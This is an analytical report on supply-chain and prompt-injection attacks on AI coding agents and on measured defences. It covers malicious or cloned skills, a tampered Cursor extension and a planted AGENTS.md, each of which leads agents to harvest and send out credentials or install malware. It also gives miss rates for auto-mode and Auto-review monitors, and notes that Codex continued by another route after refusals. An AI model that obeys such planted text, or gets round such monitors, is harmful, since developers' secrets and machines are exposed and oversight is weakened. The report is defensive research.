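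The code tried to install a *backdoor*, a hidden way for the attacker to log in to the machine later. Cursor says this failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, and Hall found that mistakes in the attacker's code also interfered. But the code still sent the attacker details such as the username and the machine's internet address. It also saved the attacker's login key on the machine and left scripts that kept running, so uninstalling the extension might not be enough to clean the machine.

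Many of the developers who got the altered copy of the extension may have done nothing that day to install it. KIberblick's *Claude-Code-Erweiterung in Cursor mit Backdoor* (2026), a German news report, cites the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that Cursor had updated the extension automatically. A developer could therefore have checked the genuine extension carefully months earlier and still received the malicious one.

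According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, the attacker got in with an access key that Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for Cursor, had exposed. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of these records contained login keys that nobody had removed. Those keys helped the attacker move through other Cursor systems to the store of cached copies from which the marketplace serves extensions, and so reach other developers.

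Cursor counted at most 5,000 users who could have received the malicious copies. Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never carried them. Hall's employer, Phorion, sells security monitoring for Macs and discovered the attack from the extension's behavior on users' machines.

Pinning might not have helped. Cursor later found that the attacker had tampered with versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and 2.1.312 also exists as a genuine release. A developer who asked Cursor's marketplace for exactly that version that day could have received the altered copy. A *checksum*, a short code computed from a file's contents, would have revealed the change, but only to someone who had the genuine file's checksum to compare it with.

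### Skills that changed after people had checked them

Attackers can also wait until a skill has built up a good record. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported in August. The attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh and gave the copies nearly identical names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had many installs, the attackers added instructions for the agent to gather login keys, cloud passwords and database credentials and send them out.

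The malicious skills relied on the agent's access to the developer's files. A skill doesn't need its own password-stealing program if the agent can already read the passwords and will follow written instructions to collect them. Almost a third of the dangerous skills that Zenity identified also used Claude Code or OpenClaw to install malware.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but Zenity could not say how many people the attackers had robbed. The figure counts installs rather than people, and some installs presumably date from when the skills were still harmless. Copied skills don't normally update themselves, so some early users may still have the harmless version.

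Microsoft and Vercel, which owns skills.sh, removed the skills that Zenity had identified. This stopped new installs, but anyone who already had a malicious copy had to delete it themselves. TechRadar didn't report how long the skills were malicious before Zenity found them.

In June, the security company AIR had shown that an attacker does not need to change the skill itself. It published a skill advertised as a way to design a landing page for a brand with one of Google's design tools. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent to an AIR-controlled web page for instructions on setting up the tool. After the skill had passed review, AIR changed the instructions on that page.

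Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that a fake skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. Even a perfect scanner would have found little in the skill's own files, because the dangerous part did not exist yet when the skill was scanned.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the developer Hoppe (2026) traced the skill on GitHub and found it still available in a public collection three months later. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions, since if a tool changes often, it makes sense to send the agent to the latest documentation and let it handle the installation.

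Hoppe also argues that anyone who doesn't already know the address of Google's tool has no chance of noticing the trick. This seems too pessimistic. The link led to a domain that merely contained the product's name, and a developer who looked up the real address would have seen the difference within a minute. But few people think to check a documentation link, and the check would fail if an attacker took over the genuine page.

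Hoppe says users gave permission for all of this when they installed the skill. An agent that asks before running commands would still prompt the user about the installation, but the command could look routine, as in the attack Willison imagined.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October, a coding agent on a company's machine tried to install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The developer had not asked for it. The agent had started in the Downloads folder and found an AGENTS.md file there, which presented the package as part of the setup. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. (Markdown is the plain text format that most instruction files use.)

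The developer had adopted the AGENTS.md file without knowing it. Most people treat text files as harmless, which is reasonable if only people read them, but an agent treats an AGENTS.md file as guidance. According to VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the malicious step near the end. A developer who opened it and read only the first page would probably have seen nothing wrong.

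Nobody knows how the file reached the machine or how long it had been there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, under a name set by the page. The file could plausibly have arrived this way, but it could also have come in a download that someone requested.

Forever then tested whether agents would follow such files. Codex did so in more than 90% of attempts. Forever's figure for Claude Code was about half, according to rulestack (2026) in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. The tests show that the attack can work on both agents, but they did not measure how many such files are on real machines.

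Forever found the attack on only one customer's machine, where it failed, so the known damage was small. The warning came from an ordinary check against known malicious packages, and `function-color` belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. If the same file had named a package that nobody had yet reported, the installation might have gone ahead.

Forever argues that people don't have to make a mistake for this attack to work. That's partly right, because the file can arrive without any action by the developer, but it also matters where the developer starts the agent. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, advises developers never to start an agent there or in any other folder they don't control. Unlike most advice about reading outside code, this is easy to follow. It doesn't help a developer who downloads a stranger's project and starts the agent inside it,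 which is a normal way to work.

### "Improved" copies of popular skills

The longest-running of the five cases began in July. Attackers published copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code, including one called ponytail and one named after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and advertised them as better versions. The copies also installed MopsStealer, a Windows program that steals passwords. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the copies still did what the originals did, so users had little reason to suspect them.

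The attackers relied on developers searching for a useful skill and copying what they found. They may also have inflated the projects' popularity. Five of the malicious projects had 2,482 stars in total, and AIR, which also reported this campaign, suspects many were fake. The familiar names may have mattered more than the stars, since bought stars seem to attract few real users.

AIR found 487 public GitHub projects that still carried the malicious files on November 26. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the attacker's original account was gone by then, but 413 *forks* of its projects (copies under other GitHub accounts) remained. Copying therefore kept the malware available, much as it had spread the hallucinated package name in January.

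The remaining 74 projects came from other parts of the campaign. Fifty-one were connected with a fake PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI, and three were fraudulent AI desktop programs. The last 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker did this with a stolen GitHub key. Those 20 are the most worrying for a careful developer, because both the project and its owner were genuine.

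*TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the attackers used the genuine updater of Notepad++, a well-known text editor, to load the stealer. The updater carried a valid digital signature, so a check of that program alone would have found nothing wrong. The stealer could take any passwords it found in the user's account, and one version of the plugin ran its installer with administrator rights.

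In late November, one malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed three separate security audits. Nobody had submitted its malicious files to VirusTotal. Nobody seems to know how many people ran any of these copies.

### What is old about these attacks

Attackers exploited trust in popular packages long before developers had coding agents. In 2018, the original author of event-stream, a widely used npm package, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The volunteer made harmless changes and then added a dependency with hidden code that tried to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet program. Developers who had chosen event-stream because it was long established and widely used got the new dependency through routine updates.

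The cloned skills followed nearly the same pattern as event-stream. In both cases, people had good reason to think the code was harmless when they chose it, and the attackers waited before exploiting that trust. The main difference is that the event-stream attacker took over an established package, while the people behind the clones had to build up their own install counts.

Attacks on established packages continue. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers altered two genuine packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI systems, to steal developers' credentials. One is a plugin for OpenClaw. According to ClawBeat's 2026 summary of the article, which has the same title, the attackers got the keys they needed from MemTensor's own release system. The plugin's malicious code ran when the agent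 started or searched its memory, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

With agents, though, an attack can arrive as text instead of code. Operating systems normally ask before they run a program from the internet, and package scanners look for suspicious code. A text file passes both checks easily and becomes dangerous only when an agent reads it.

An agent can also do work that an attacker would otherwise have to program. The event-stream attacker had to write code that found the wallet and took the money, whereas the people behind the cloned skills could describe what they wanted in plain language and leave the agent to find the files on each machine. This probably makes such attacks easier to write, although an agent, unlike a program, may refuse.

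### Which attacks better checking would have caught

A careful developer could probably have avoided most of the fake and cloned skills. The original authors and names were public, so comparing a copy with the original would often have been enough. The attack on Cursor's marketplace was different because the usual checks, though accurate, would have covered the wrong file.

| Incident | A check that could have worked | Why a careful developer might still have missed it |
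|---|---|---|
| Altered Claude Code extension | Comparing the file's checksum with that of the genuine release | The name, publisher and marketplace were right, and the update could be automatic |
| Cloned skills | Comparing the name and author with the original | The first version was harmless, and the install count was high |
| AIR's staged skill | Looking up the design tool's real address | The skill had no malicious code, and the linked page changed later |
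| Instruction file in Downloads | Looking for instruction files before starting the agent | Nobody knew the file was there, and most of it looked ordinary |
| "Improved" skills | Finding the original author and looking through the folder | The copies worked, and 20 of the affected projects were genuine |

Several of these checks work only if the developer does them at the right time. A developer who read a cloned skill before installing it during the harmless period would have found nothing wrong. They would have had to read it again after each update, and nobody in the interviews described doing that with packages.

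A delay before installing new versions would have helped in some cases. A developer who waited a day would have avoided the malicious extension, since Cursor removed it after 11 hours. Waiting would have done little against the "improved" skills, which were available for more than four months. It could have made things worse with the clones, because they became dangerous later.

A sandbox that kept the agent away from login keys would have protected those keys from the cloned skills, which worked by having the agent collect them. But it would not have contained the altered editor extension, which ran inside the editor with the developer's own access.

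### What incident reports can prove

A report of a real attack shows that someone tried it and roughly how it worked. It can also disprove a general claim, for example that any skill passed by three scanners must be safe, but it can't show how often attacks succeed.

The reports also give only indirect evidence of developers' habits. None of these companies has published interviews with the people who installed the malicious files, so we have to infer their habits from the attackers' methods. An attacker who buys stars presumably thinks that stars persuade developers, but the attacker may be wrong, and developers may have found the skill through a link from a colleague.

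Security companies, which have a commercial interest in the subject, wrote most of the first-hand accounts. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that its post is also advertising. That is a reason to be careful with Forever's estimates of how common the danger is, but not to dismiss its finding, since a company with monitoring software on customers' machines is in the best position to notice such an attack.

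Forever's own summary shows why, because it makes two quite different claims. One is that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. The other is that half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants, with no mention of the folder. Even the first is a share of customers, so a large company may count because a single employee did it once.

Companies that suffer an attack have the opposite incentive, to make it sound small. Cursor's first notice said that at most 5,000 users "were affected". A later notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added the second altered version and omitted the number. The November account gave the 5,000 figure again, but for users who had "potentially received" the malicious copy. The changes look more like an investigation in progress than an attempt to hide anything, and the last wording is the most precise. But anyone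 who quoted the first notice would have stated the figure with more certainty than Cursor later did.

News reports tend to present exposure as harm. TechRadar's headline says malicious skills are "hitting more victims than ever", but the article says Zenity couldn't tell how many victims there were. IT之家's headline says attackers had compromised more than 480 open-source projects, but only 20 of the 487 were legitimate projects that the attacker had broken into. Most of the rest were copies of the attacker's own work.

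A download harms someone only if it reaches a person's machine, the malicious version runs, and the attack works there. The hidden code in the event-stream attack targeted one wallet program, so most people who downloaded the package were never in danger. In the Cursor attack, thousands of people may have received the extension, but the attacker could have logged in to few of their machines.

Some counts may instead be too low, because most failed attacks go unreported, as do successful ones that nobody notices. Forever found one planted file. If its software covered 1% of the machines where such a file might be, and its customers were typical, the obvious estimate would be 100 files in total, but a single find is compatible with anything from about three to about 560. The true range is wider because Forever's customers are probably not typical and nobody has published the real coverage.

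For the same reason, five incidents in six months don't prove that agents have made developers less safe. Attackers may be moving from packages to skills because developers are, and security companies have also started looking for attacks on agents and publishing what they find. To measure the added risk, researchers would need to count successful attacks among similar developers with and without agents, and none of these reports includes that count.

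## Interventions tested on copied code and packages

Researchers and toolmakers have tried to get developers to handle outside code more safely, and some have measured how developers responded. These interventions can work in three ways. They can help developers *decide better*, for example by warning them that a snippet uses broken encryption. They can make the safe choice *easier*, for example by offering a corrected line in the editor that developers can insert with one click. Or they can *remove the decision*, for example by having the package manager refuse to install any release less than a week old.

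These approaches fail in different circumstances. Helping developers make better decisions requires them to pay attention every time, which people can't sustain. Making a good choice easy also works for people who aren't paying attention, but they will accept a bad suggestion just as readily, as the professionals with the poisoned snippet generator did. A rule that removes the decision requires attention only from the person who sets it, but that person's mistakes affect everyone who relies on the rule.

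### Warnings that include the answer

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto, a Python package for encryption, to print a warning in the terminal when a program used one of its insecure functions. The warning showed the problem and the line responsible, and included an explanation of the danger, a secure replacement and instructions for turning the warning off.

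The researchers randomly assigned Python developers to the altered package or the original, then asked them to create and store an encryption key and encrypt a text. Fifty-three people, nearly all professionals, produced usable results. Both groups read that the app was for volunteers in dangerous places whose devices might be seized, so everyone had a reason to care about security.

Developers triggered the warning in 11 cases and then made the code secure in eight (73%). In the control group, developers wrote the same kinds of insecure code in 22 cases and corrected it in one. The difference is very large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases (p < 0.01).

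However, the warning appeared in only 11 of the 22 cases in which the group with the altered package wrote insecure code. Even a persuasive warning can help only with mistakes that somebody anticipated, and this one didn't cover some, such as a predictable starting value for the encryption. The group fixed eight of the 22 cases, a little over a third.

On the encryption task, seven developers saw the warning and five ended up with secure code. Only two of the five used the suggested line unchanged. The other three switched to the recommended encryption method but set it up differently, two of them apparently because they had trouble getting the suggestion to work. These three seem to have understood the advice rather than just pasting it. But every warning included replacement code, so the experiment can't show how well the explanation would have worked alone.

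The weakest point is the dropout rate. About 78% of those who started with the altered package quit, compared with 55% of those who started with the original, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the end. Gorski and colleagues doubt that the warnings drove people away, because only five of the dropouts had seen one. Counting those five as failures would lower the success rate from 8 of 11 to 8 of 16, still far above 1 of 22.

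### Nudges on a forum

In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to steer developers away from insecure snippets before they copied them. They found that 99.4% of the insecure encryption examples on Stack Overflow had a secure counterpart on the site that served the same purpose. Developers who copied an insecure example could therefore almost always have copied a secure one instead.

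They built an altered version of the forum and tested it on 27 people, mostly students. For 16 of them, chosen at random, a machine learning model labeled insecure snippets with a warning and secure ones with a recommendation. Each warning linked to similar secure snippets, and anyone who copied an insecure snippet got a reminder. The other 11 used the forum without these additions. Everyone had an hour for five short Java tasks.

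| Task | Secure with nudges | Secure without nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an encryption method | 87% | 82% |
| Create an encryption key | 85% | 40% |
| Accept only the right server's certificate | 77% | 33% |
| Create a random starting value for encryption | 46% | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Choose a secure version of the connection protocol | 38% | Lower, but possibly by chance |

The nudges made a clear difference on two of the five tasks. Fischer and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both, which is hard to reconcile with such small groups. Based on their percentages, 11 of 13 people with nudges and about 4 of 10 without them created a secure key. The same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, and for the certificate task it gives about 0.04. The evidence is still reasonable, since the nudged group also did better across all five tasks combined (p < 0.01),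 but it is weaker than the published p-values for the two tasks indicate.

Participants copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones, whether or not they saw warnings. But those who saw warnings tended to discard the insecure snippets afterwards, and on the first three tasks in the table none of them pasted one into a solution. The researchers credit the reminder, which appeared just as people were about to use the code. Participants clicked the links to safer snippets only 22 times, although most remembered seeing them.

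The two weaker results show how each kind of help can fail. On the starting value task, four people pasted insecure code that the model had wrongly labeled as recommended. Others combined pieces of several secure snippets into an insecure program. On the connection task, every insecure solution came from a snippet that carried a clear warning. Participants had seen the warning, which was correct, but used the code anyway, perhaps because it worked and their time was limited.

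### Fixes inside the editor

An explanation may have little effect unless it comes with a fix. FixDroid, a plugin for Android developers, highlights insecure code as they type and can offer to replace it. Gorski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with the plugin wrote significantly more secure code than people without it.

Before that experiment, nine developers tried an early version of the plugin. It offered ready-made fixes for a network task and a database task, but only written warnings for an encryption task. All nine read the warnings, and eight of them wrote insecure encryption code anyway. The researchers then added a fix for encryption and ran the main experiment with about 40 professionals and students, some of whom had the plugin's warnings and fixes switched off. The share of secure solutions was more than twice as high with the plugin as without it on the encryption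 and network tasks, but differed little on the database task.

The trial run had no comparison group, so the contrast between the two versions is only suggestive. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The plugin multiplied the odds of a secure solution by an estimated factor of about 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 158.

Nguyen, Derr and colleagues extended the idea from snippets to packages in *Up2Dep*. Their plugin flags packages that are outdated or have known security problems, checks whether a newer version would work with the developer's existing code, and offers to switch to it. The compatibility check addresses a common reason developers don't update, the fear of breaking their program.

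The researchers tested the plugin on developers' own projects, a more realistic setting than a laboratory. Of 56 developers, 30 applied at least one fix, for a total of 116 fixes in 34 projects. Only eight of the 116 replaced a version that had a known security problem, and the rest were ordinary updates. Developers gave feedback on 60 fixes, reporting that 80% had worked and four had not.

This study had no comparison group either. People who install a plugin for updating packages presumably want to update them, and some would have done so without it. The plugin can't fix everything it finds. Nguyen and colleagues found that 233 of 1,725 libraries (13.5%) had security problems in their own dependencies, which developers don't normally see. They added warnings for these problems, but only the library's maintainers can properly fix them.

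### Bots that propose updates

A bot can go further than a plugin by preparing the update before the developer has thought about it. The developer only has to merge the finished pull request. Researchers have studied these bots on a much larger scale than any other intervention in this area, but without random assignment.

Mirhosseini and Parnin, in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, compared three groups of JavaScript projects on GitHub, 7,470 in total. The first group used Greenkeeper, an early bot that opened a pull request for each new release of a package. The second displayed a *badge*, a small image on the project's page that turned red when its packages were out of date. The third used neither.

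| | Bot | Badge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 2,578 | 3,619 | 1,273 |
| Average stars | 360 | 337 | 186 |
| Average upgrades per package | 3.56 | 3.11 | 2.26 |
| Average days between updates | 85 | 113 | 114 |

Projects with the bot upgraded about 1.6 times as often as projects with neither the bot nor the badge, and projects with the badge upgraded about 1.4 times as often. The badge shows visitors that a project is behind on upgrades but doesn't make upgrading easier, so any effect would have to come from the developers' concern about how the project looks.

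The last row of the table is a reason for some caution. Badge projects upgraded more times than projects with neither the badge nor the bot, yet they waited just as long between updates. They may have been older and had more time to accumulate upgrades. If so, the wait between updates is a better measure of the bot's effect than the number of upgrades. By that measure, projects with the bot updated about 1.3 times as fast as the others, less than the headline figure of 1.6.

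Developers merged 32% of Greenkeeper's pull requests in projects that ran automatic tests on them, and 27% in other projects. Failed tests explain some of the unmerged requests, but less than half. Of every 100 requests with tests, about 24 failed and 76 passed, so at least 44 passed but were not merged.

Developers can leave a request unmerged and still keep the package up to date. Some package authors publish several releases in quick succession, each of which produces a request, and the developer needs only the last. Some developers also prefer to collect updates and install them together by hand. A low merge rate therefore shows that the bot creates many unnecessary requests, but it doesn't measure how many updates the project missed.

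Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, seems to do better. In one large sample of active projects, developers merged about 70% of half a million routine Dependabot requests, typically within about four hours. Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha (2024), in *Dependabot and security pull requests*, studied 1.7 million projects and likewise found that developers accept most of its security requests, usually within 48 hours. But Dependabot closed many others, mainly because a newer version replaced the proposed one before developers acted on them. Merge times exclude these requests and so make developers look more responsive than they are.

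In their Maven study, Hasan and colleagues measured the delay between the release of a security fix and a project's adoption of it. The median was 10.4 days for projects in which Dependabot regularly proposed new versions and 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot, the largest difference in any of the observational studies. But projects had these regular proposals switched on for only 8.5% of the adoptions, even though 78% of the projects had used Dependabot in some form at some point.

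The same data suggest why a bot might help so much. Most of the delay came before a pull request or issue about the update appeared. In the two most common sequences of events, it appeared a median of 105 and 57.5 days after the flaw became public, and the project adopted the fix a median of zero and six days after that. Measuring only from the pull request or issue would therefore make these projects look fast.

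### Why projects with bots may differ from the start

Maintainers chose for themselves whether to install the bot. Those who did probably cared about updates already and had time to deal with them, and they may have had good tests that made merging safe. Such projects would have updated faster than average even without the bot. In Mirhosseini and Parnin's data, projects with the bot had almost twice as many stars and more than twice as many open issues as projects without a tool, so they were clearly more popular and probably busier.

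Comparing projects with their own past avoids part of this problem. Among 613 JavaScript projects that adopted Dependabot, packages were on average 74 days behind the newest version three months before adoption, 49 days behind on the day of adoption, and 25 days behind three months later. The projects were therefore catching up about as quickly before they had the bot as afterwards. Someone who compared only the last two figures would credit Dependabot with an improvement that may already have been under way.

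Dependabot probably had some effect. In a statistical model that accounts for the earlier trend, there is a sudden drop of about 31 days at adoption, which is hard to explain by gradual improvement. But a maintainer may well tidy up all of a project's packages in the same week as installing the bot. The sample also excluded projects that stopped using Dependabot within 90 days, which are presumably the ones it helped least.

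The same objection applies to Hasan and colleagues' tenfold difference. It also covers only projects that adopted the fix, so it can't show whether a bot makes a neglected project more likely to update at all. Researchers could test this by offering the bot to a random half of a group of projects and following all of them, including those that never update.

### Rules that act without the developer

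When a bot opens a pull request, a developer still decides whether to merge it. *Automatic merging* removes that decision, usually on the condition that the project's tests pass. Rebatchi and colleagues found that this cuts the time to merge a security update to a few minutes, the fastest result of any intervention here. Removing the decision doesn't by itself make a project safe, because tests check whether the program still works, and a malicious release can easily pass them.

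GitHub dropped Dependabot's built-in option for automatic merging in 2021, amid a debate over whether it could spread malicious packages. Some developers have since rebuilt it with other tools. Research cited by Tanaka and colleagues found that such tools merged 8.2% of Dependabot's pull requests, and that more than half of the update schedules in Dependabot settings were daily. A project that checks for updates daily and merges them automatically could install a malicious release within a day.

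A minimum release age is meant to reduce that danger by making the bot or package manager wait a set number of days before it proposes or installs a new version, so that others have time to discover anything malicious. Renovate, another update bot, has had such a setting since 2019, originally because authors sometimes withdrew a new npm release within days, which broke projects that had already adopted it. GitHub added one to Dependabot in July 2025, calling it a *cooldown*, and npm and several other package managers now have similar settings.

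Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 of the most popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot. Only 135 (about 9%) had adopted its cooldown at any point up to the end of April 2026, although that period included a full month after the attack on axios. The rate may be even lower among less popular projects.

Nearly all adopters set one general delay, and about 64% of those delays were seven days. Fewer than 10% used the finer settings, which allow a longer wait for a major upgrade than for a small bug fix. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that tools should supply a sensible default and leave the finer settings to the few who need them. This seems right, because people who adopt a new security feature early are presumably more interested in its settings than most, and even they rarely used the finer ones.

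Perhaps the most useful finding is that, of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a *linter*, a program that checks a project's files for bad practices. The warning led to one decision that applied to every later update. This is a much better use of a developer's attention than a warning about each new release, because developers can't learn to ignore a warning that has to work only once.

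Tanaka and colleagues measured how many projects turned the delay on, not how many malicious releases it kept out. The delay also works only if it is configured correctly. One project wrote `default: 4` in its settings instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot ignored the entry and applied no delay.

Registries and package managers can remove other decisions in a similar way. They can require a second login step from everyone who publishes a package, reject uploads that contain a password or key, or refuse to run install scripts without explicit permission. Such rules achieve less when they need many exceptions. If half of a project's packages won't install without their scripts, the developer again has to answer a prompt for each one. A rule may also block a route that the attacker doesn't need. A stricter login wouldn't have stopped the event-stream attack, for example, because the original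 author had willingly handed over the package.

### What the safer behavior costs

In the short experiments, the help hindered developers very little. Gorski and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the code worked (86% of solutions from the group with the altered package and 90% from the control group) or in how easy developers found the package to use. Fischer and colleagues also found no loss of working code. But these experiments tested warnings in the best case, during an hour with a new tool. The participants had not seen the same message every working day for a year or learned that some of the messages were wrong.

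In Mirhosseini and Parnin's survey of 62 developers, one complained of "too many darn notifications", and others expected to ignore notifications from any new source. Another objected that update bots create a false sense of urgency in less experienced engineers, who then chase updates instead of improving the product. This complaint is fair if most of the updates bring no security benefit, as was true of 108 of the 116 fixes in the Up2Dep test.

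Easier updates also break things more often. Developers who used Greenkeeper made 22,063 downgrades and 136,459 upgrades, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades, and they typically downgraded within two or three days. Presumably they had merged an update that looked fine, then found it didn't work. Such experiences can undo the bot's benefit. One developer in the survey had stopped updating a working program after a single bad release and asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?"

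A bad fix does more harm than a bad warning. A scanner that wrongly flags safe code wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, but a tool that wrongly recommends insecure code, as the altered forum did, leaves a developer who trusts it worse off than one who had no help. Toolmakers therefore have to be more certain before offering a fix than before issuing a warning, which limits how many problems one-click fixes can cover.

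Rules that remove the decision require the least attention from developers, but they have drawbacks. A delay before installing new releases holds up security fixes that aren't exempt, and it relies on somebody else to discover a malicious release during the wait. Automatic scanners can do this without installing anything on a real project, but if the discovery depends on a victim noticing the damage, a delay that everyone adopts would only postpone the attack by a week. About 9% of popular projects use Dependabot's cooldown, so that problem is still far off, and for now the projects that wait benefit from others installing new releases first.

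## Interventions tested on coding agents

A safety measure for coding agents can reduce the number of permission prompts, reduce the harm agents do, or change how developers behave. Toolmakers have mostly published figures on prompts, which are the easiest to count. But bypass mode also removes nearly every prompt, so fewer prompts make developers safer only if something else catches the dangerous actions.

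### What auto mode checks

Auto mode's classifier reviews every action except file reads, edits inside the project and anything a narrow allow rule covers. The actions it reviews include shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Anthropic gives the classifier the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. The classifier compares each action with more than 20 rules, covering things like destroying data, sending it out, turning off logging and searching for login keys. It also checks whether the developer asked for the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorize the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

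The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes or no that leans toward blocking, and the second reasons through the actions that the first one flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic published these results:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

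The second stage cuts mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the developer had agreed to.

After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the developer, or stops if it is running unattended. Anthropic intends the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

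On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging these users for the classifier's extra processing. Developers who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first.

A new default applies even to developers who would never look for a safety setting, so it could change behavior more than any warning. But its effect on safety depends on what those developers were doing before, and Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many had used bypass mode and how many had read every prompt carefully.

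### Harm in real sessions

The best evidence that auto mode reduces harm in normal use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

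These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged every harmful one, 1,000 flagged manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm, and 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions would include 72. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but more harm. Under these assumptions, this happens whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged (6.3 divided by 2.4). Auto mode sessions may well be flagged more often, since the agent can work longer without stopping. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

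The developers also weren't assigned to a mode at random. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most of its users, or their employers, had presumably chosen it. These users may have been more experienced, or may have used manual approval for risky work on live systems, as Anthropic advises. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is.

In a manually approved session, the developer may have understood that a command would delete something and approved it. The grading model could still count this as harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, because approving an action isn't the same as requesting it. Some of the 6.3% may therefore be informed decisions, although the experiment with paid testers suggests that many approvals are uninformed.

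The result still favors auto mode, but only weakly. The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, whose users probably have the most to gain from auto mode.

Anthropic also commissioned tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, the test mainly shows that the models resisted the attacks and provides little evidence about the classifier.

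The same test gives better evidence for Auto-review, a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex. With full access and no reviewer, 19% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 5.8% with Auto-review on. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test. OpenAI has since updated the feature.

Results like these depend heavily on the test cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed far more when they deliberately left the limits of the developer's request unclear. They attribute the increase to the different kind of task.

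Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but this may be because productive teams adopted it first. If auto mode did cause the increase, reviewers also have about 25% more pull requests from these users to review.

### One boundary in place of many prompts

A sandbox replaces many separate approvals with one decision about what the agent can access. The agent can then run hundreds of commands without asking for approval, because a bad command can damage only what is inside the sandbox.

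Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project but blocks the network by default. Nobody has reported whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sandbox and an automatic reviewer handled a sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. The other 720 needed approval to go outside it, and each would have interrupted a developer in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. OpenAI bases its claim of "roughly 200x" fewer stops on this drop from 720 interruptions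 to three.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer's approval rate on requests that users had already approved. This rate measures convenience. People approve almost everything, so close agreement with them is weak evidence of safety. The reviewer refused 90.3% of a separate set of simulated cases of overreach. It never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

The case for sandboxes relies more on how they work than on counts of harm. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like a routine task but told Claude to read the machine's cloud login keys and send them out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check for actions the user didn't request would not have caught the leak. A sandbox that blocked network access would have stopped it regardless of the instructions.

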